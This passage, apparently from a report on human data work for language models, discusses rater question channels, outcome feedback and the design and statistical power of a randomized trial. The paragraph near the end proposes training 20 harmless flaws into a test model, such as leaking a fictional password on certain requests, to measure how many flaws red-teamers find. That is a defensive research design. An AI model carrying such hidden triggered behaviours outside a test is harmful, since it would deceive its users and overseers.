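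The in-house group produced better conversations and spent more time on them, but the conversations were fewer and less diverse. The researchers didn't assign people to the groups randomly, and in-house workers were paid by the hour and outside workers by the task, so the difference in quality could come from pay or from the people themselves. Close contact with the researchers could also have reduced diversity, because people who talk often with the same researchers may come to share their idea of a good example.

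Qian and colleagues' interviews show how easily companies can miss complaints. One designer had stopped collecting comments, believing that workers exaggerated their difficulties when given a chance to complain. Another pointed out that the platform offered its feedback form only at the end, so people who left a distressing task early never saw it. A third adapted a survey tool to ask people who tried to leave why they were leaving.

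A useful channel for questions lets raters mark an item as unclear without losing pay, and gets them an answer from someone with the authority to change the instructions. The company should share the answer with everyone and record the date, because labels from before and after a change in the instructions follow different rules. It should also keep questions out of performance scores, because people who think asking makes them look incompetent will probably guess instead.

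The time staff spend answering raters' questions depends on how many of the questions are new. If 250 raters each ask one question a week and each answer takes five minutes, staff will spend about 21 hours a week answering them. If half of those questions repeat earlier ones, a searchable list of past answers could save about ten of those hours. A developer that wants raters' independent opinions should explain only what a rating question means, since telling raters which answer it prefers would mean their opinions were no longer independent.

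### A trial of outcome feedback

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned outcome feedback to people who rate or red-team language models. *Crowd Guilds* used a similar design for peer feedback. It randomly divided 300 Mechanical Turk workers into two groups, and workers in both groups assessed one another. Only one group received the assessments and a rank based on them, so the work of assessing was the same in both groups. Workers who received this feedback learned what their peers thought of them, but not what anyone did with their work.

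A vendor could test outcome feedback during a project of about six weeks. It would randomly divide its raters into two groups with the same instructions, pay and error feedback. Every week, the first group would receive a true summary of what the developer had done with an earlier batch. The second would receive a message of the same length about how many comparisons the team had completed. Without that message, the first group might improve just because it heard from the company. The vendor could send the second group the full summaries when the trial ended.

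The main outcome would be accuracy on check items that require careful reading, such as a comparison in which the more polished answer cites a nonexistent study. The better answer should be the shorter one about half the time, so that nobody can pass by going by length.

The vendor could also repeat some comparisons to see whether raters make the same choice, but the results need careful interpretation. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people became faster and more perceptive as they labeled attempts at social influence. They had to change some answers to improve, yet the groups that changed fewer answers tended to show more signs of improvement. A trial should therefore also repeat some check items and count how often raters switch from a wrong answer to a right one and from a right answer to a wrong one.

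Suppose accuracy is 70% without outcome feedback, and the vendor wants to be able to detect a rise to 73%. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect, the number of labels needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.73 × 0.27) / (0.73 − 0.70)² ≈ 3,550

This formula treats every label as independent. In reality, one person's labels resemble each other, because a careful rater tends to be careful throughout. If each rater labels m check items and the correlation between two labels from the same rater is ρ, the number has to be multiplied by:

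1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 check items per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so the trial needs about 12,250 labels, or 245 raters, in each group. Nobody knows the true correlation for this work, so a vendor should first estimate it from existing data. The table shows how much the correlation matters.

| Check items per rater | Raters per group if the correlation is 0.05 | Raters per group if it is 0.10 |
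|---|---|---|
| 20 | 346 | 515 |
| 50 | 245 | 419 |
| 200 | 194 | 371 |

Adding raters helps more than giving each one more check items. With a correlation of 0.05, each group would need at least about 178 raters, no matter how many check items each rater got.

The trial would be affordable for a large vendor. Two groups of 245 raters would label 24,500 check items in total. At four minutes per item and $16 an hour, the labeling would cost about $26,000, plus the cost of writing the items and summaries. If a fifth of all tasks were check items, each rater would work for about 17 hours.

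Dropout could spoil the comparison, as it may have done in Dow and colleagues' experiment. The vendor should report how many people left each group and include the labels they produced before leaving. Raters might also pass the summaries to colleagues in the other group. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals would reduce this, but the trial would need more people, because teammates tend to resemble each other.

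The vendor could also test error feedback with the same 490 raters by giving a quarter of them both kinds of feedback, a quarter only outcome feedback, a quarter only error feedback and a quarter neither. This works well if the two effects add up. To detect whether one kind of feedback works three points better when combined with the other, the vendor would need about four times as many raters.

A trial with red-teamers would need a known number of flaws for them to find. A developer could train 20 harmless ones into a test model, such as revealing a fictional password in response to certain kinds of request, and count how many each tester finds. If testers normally have a 5% chance of finding each flaw and outcome feedback raises this to 7%, the trial would need about 215 testers in each group, assuming the same correlation of 0.05.

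Most red teams are far smaller. A team of 50, split in half, could reliably detect an increase from 5% only if the rate rose to at least about 12%. A developer with a team that size would probably learn nothing definite from one exercise, but several developers could use the same procedure and combine their results.
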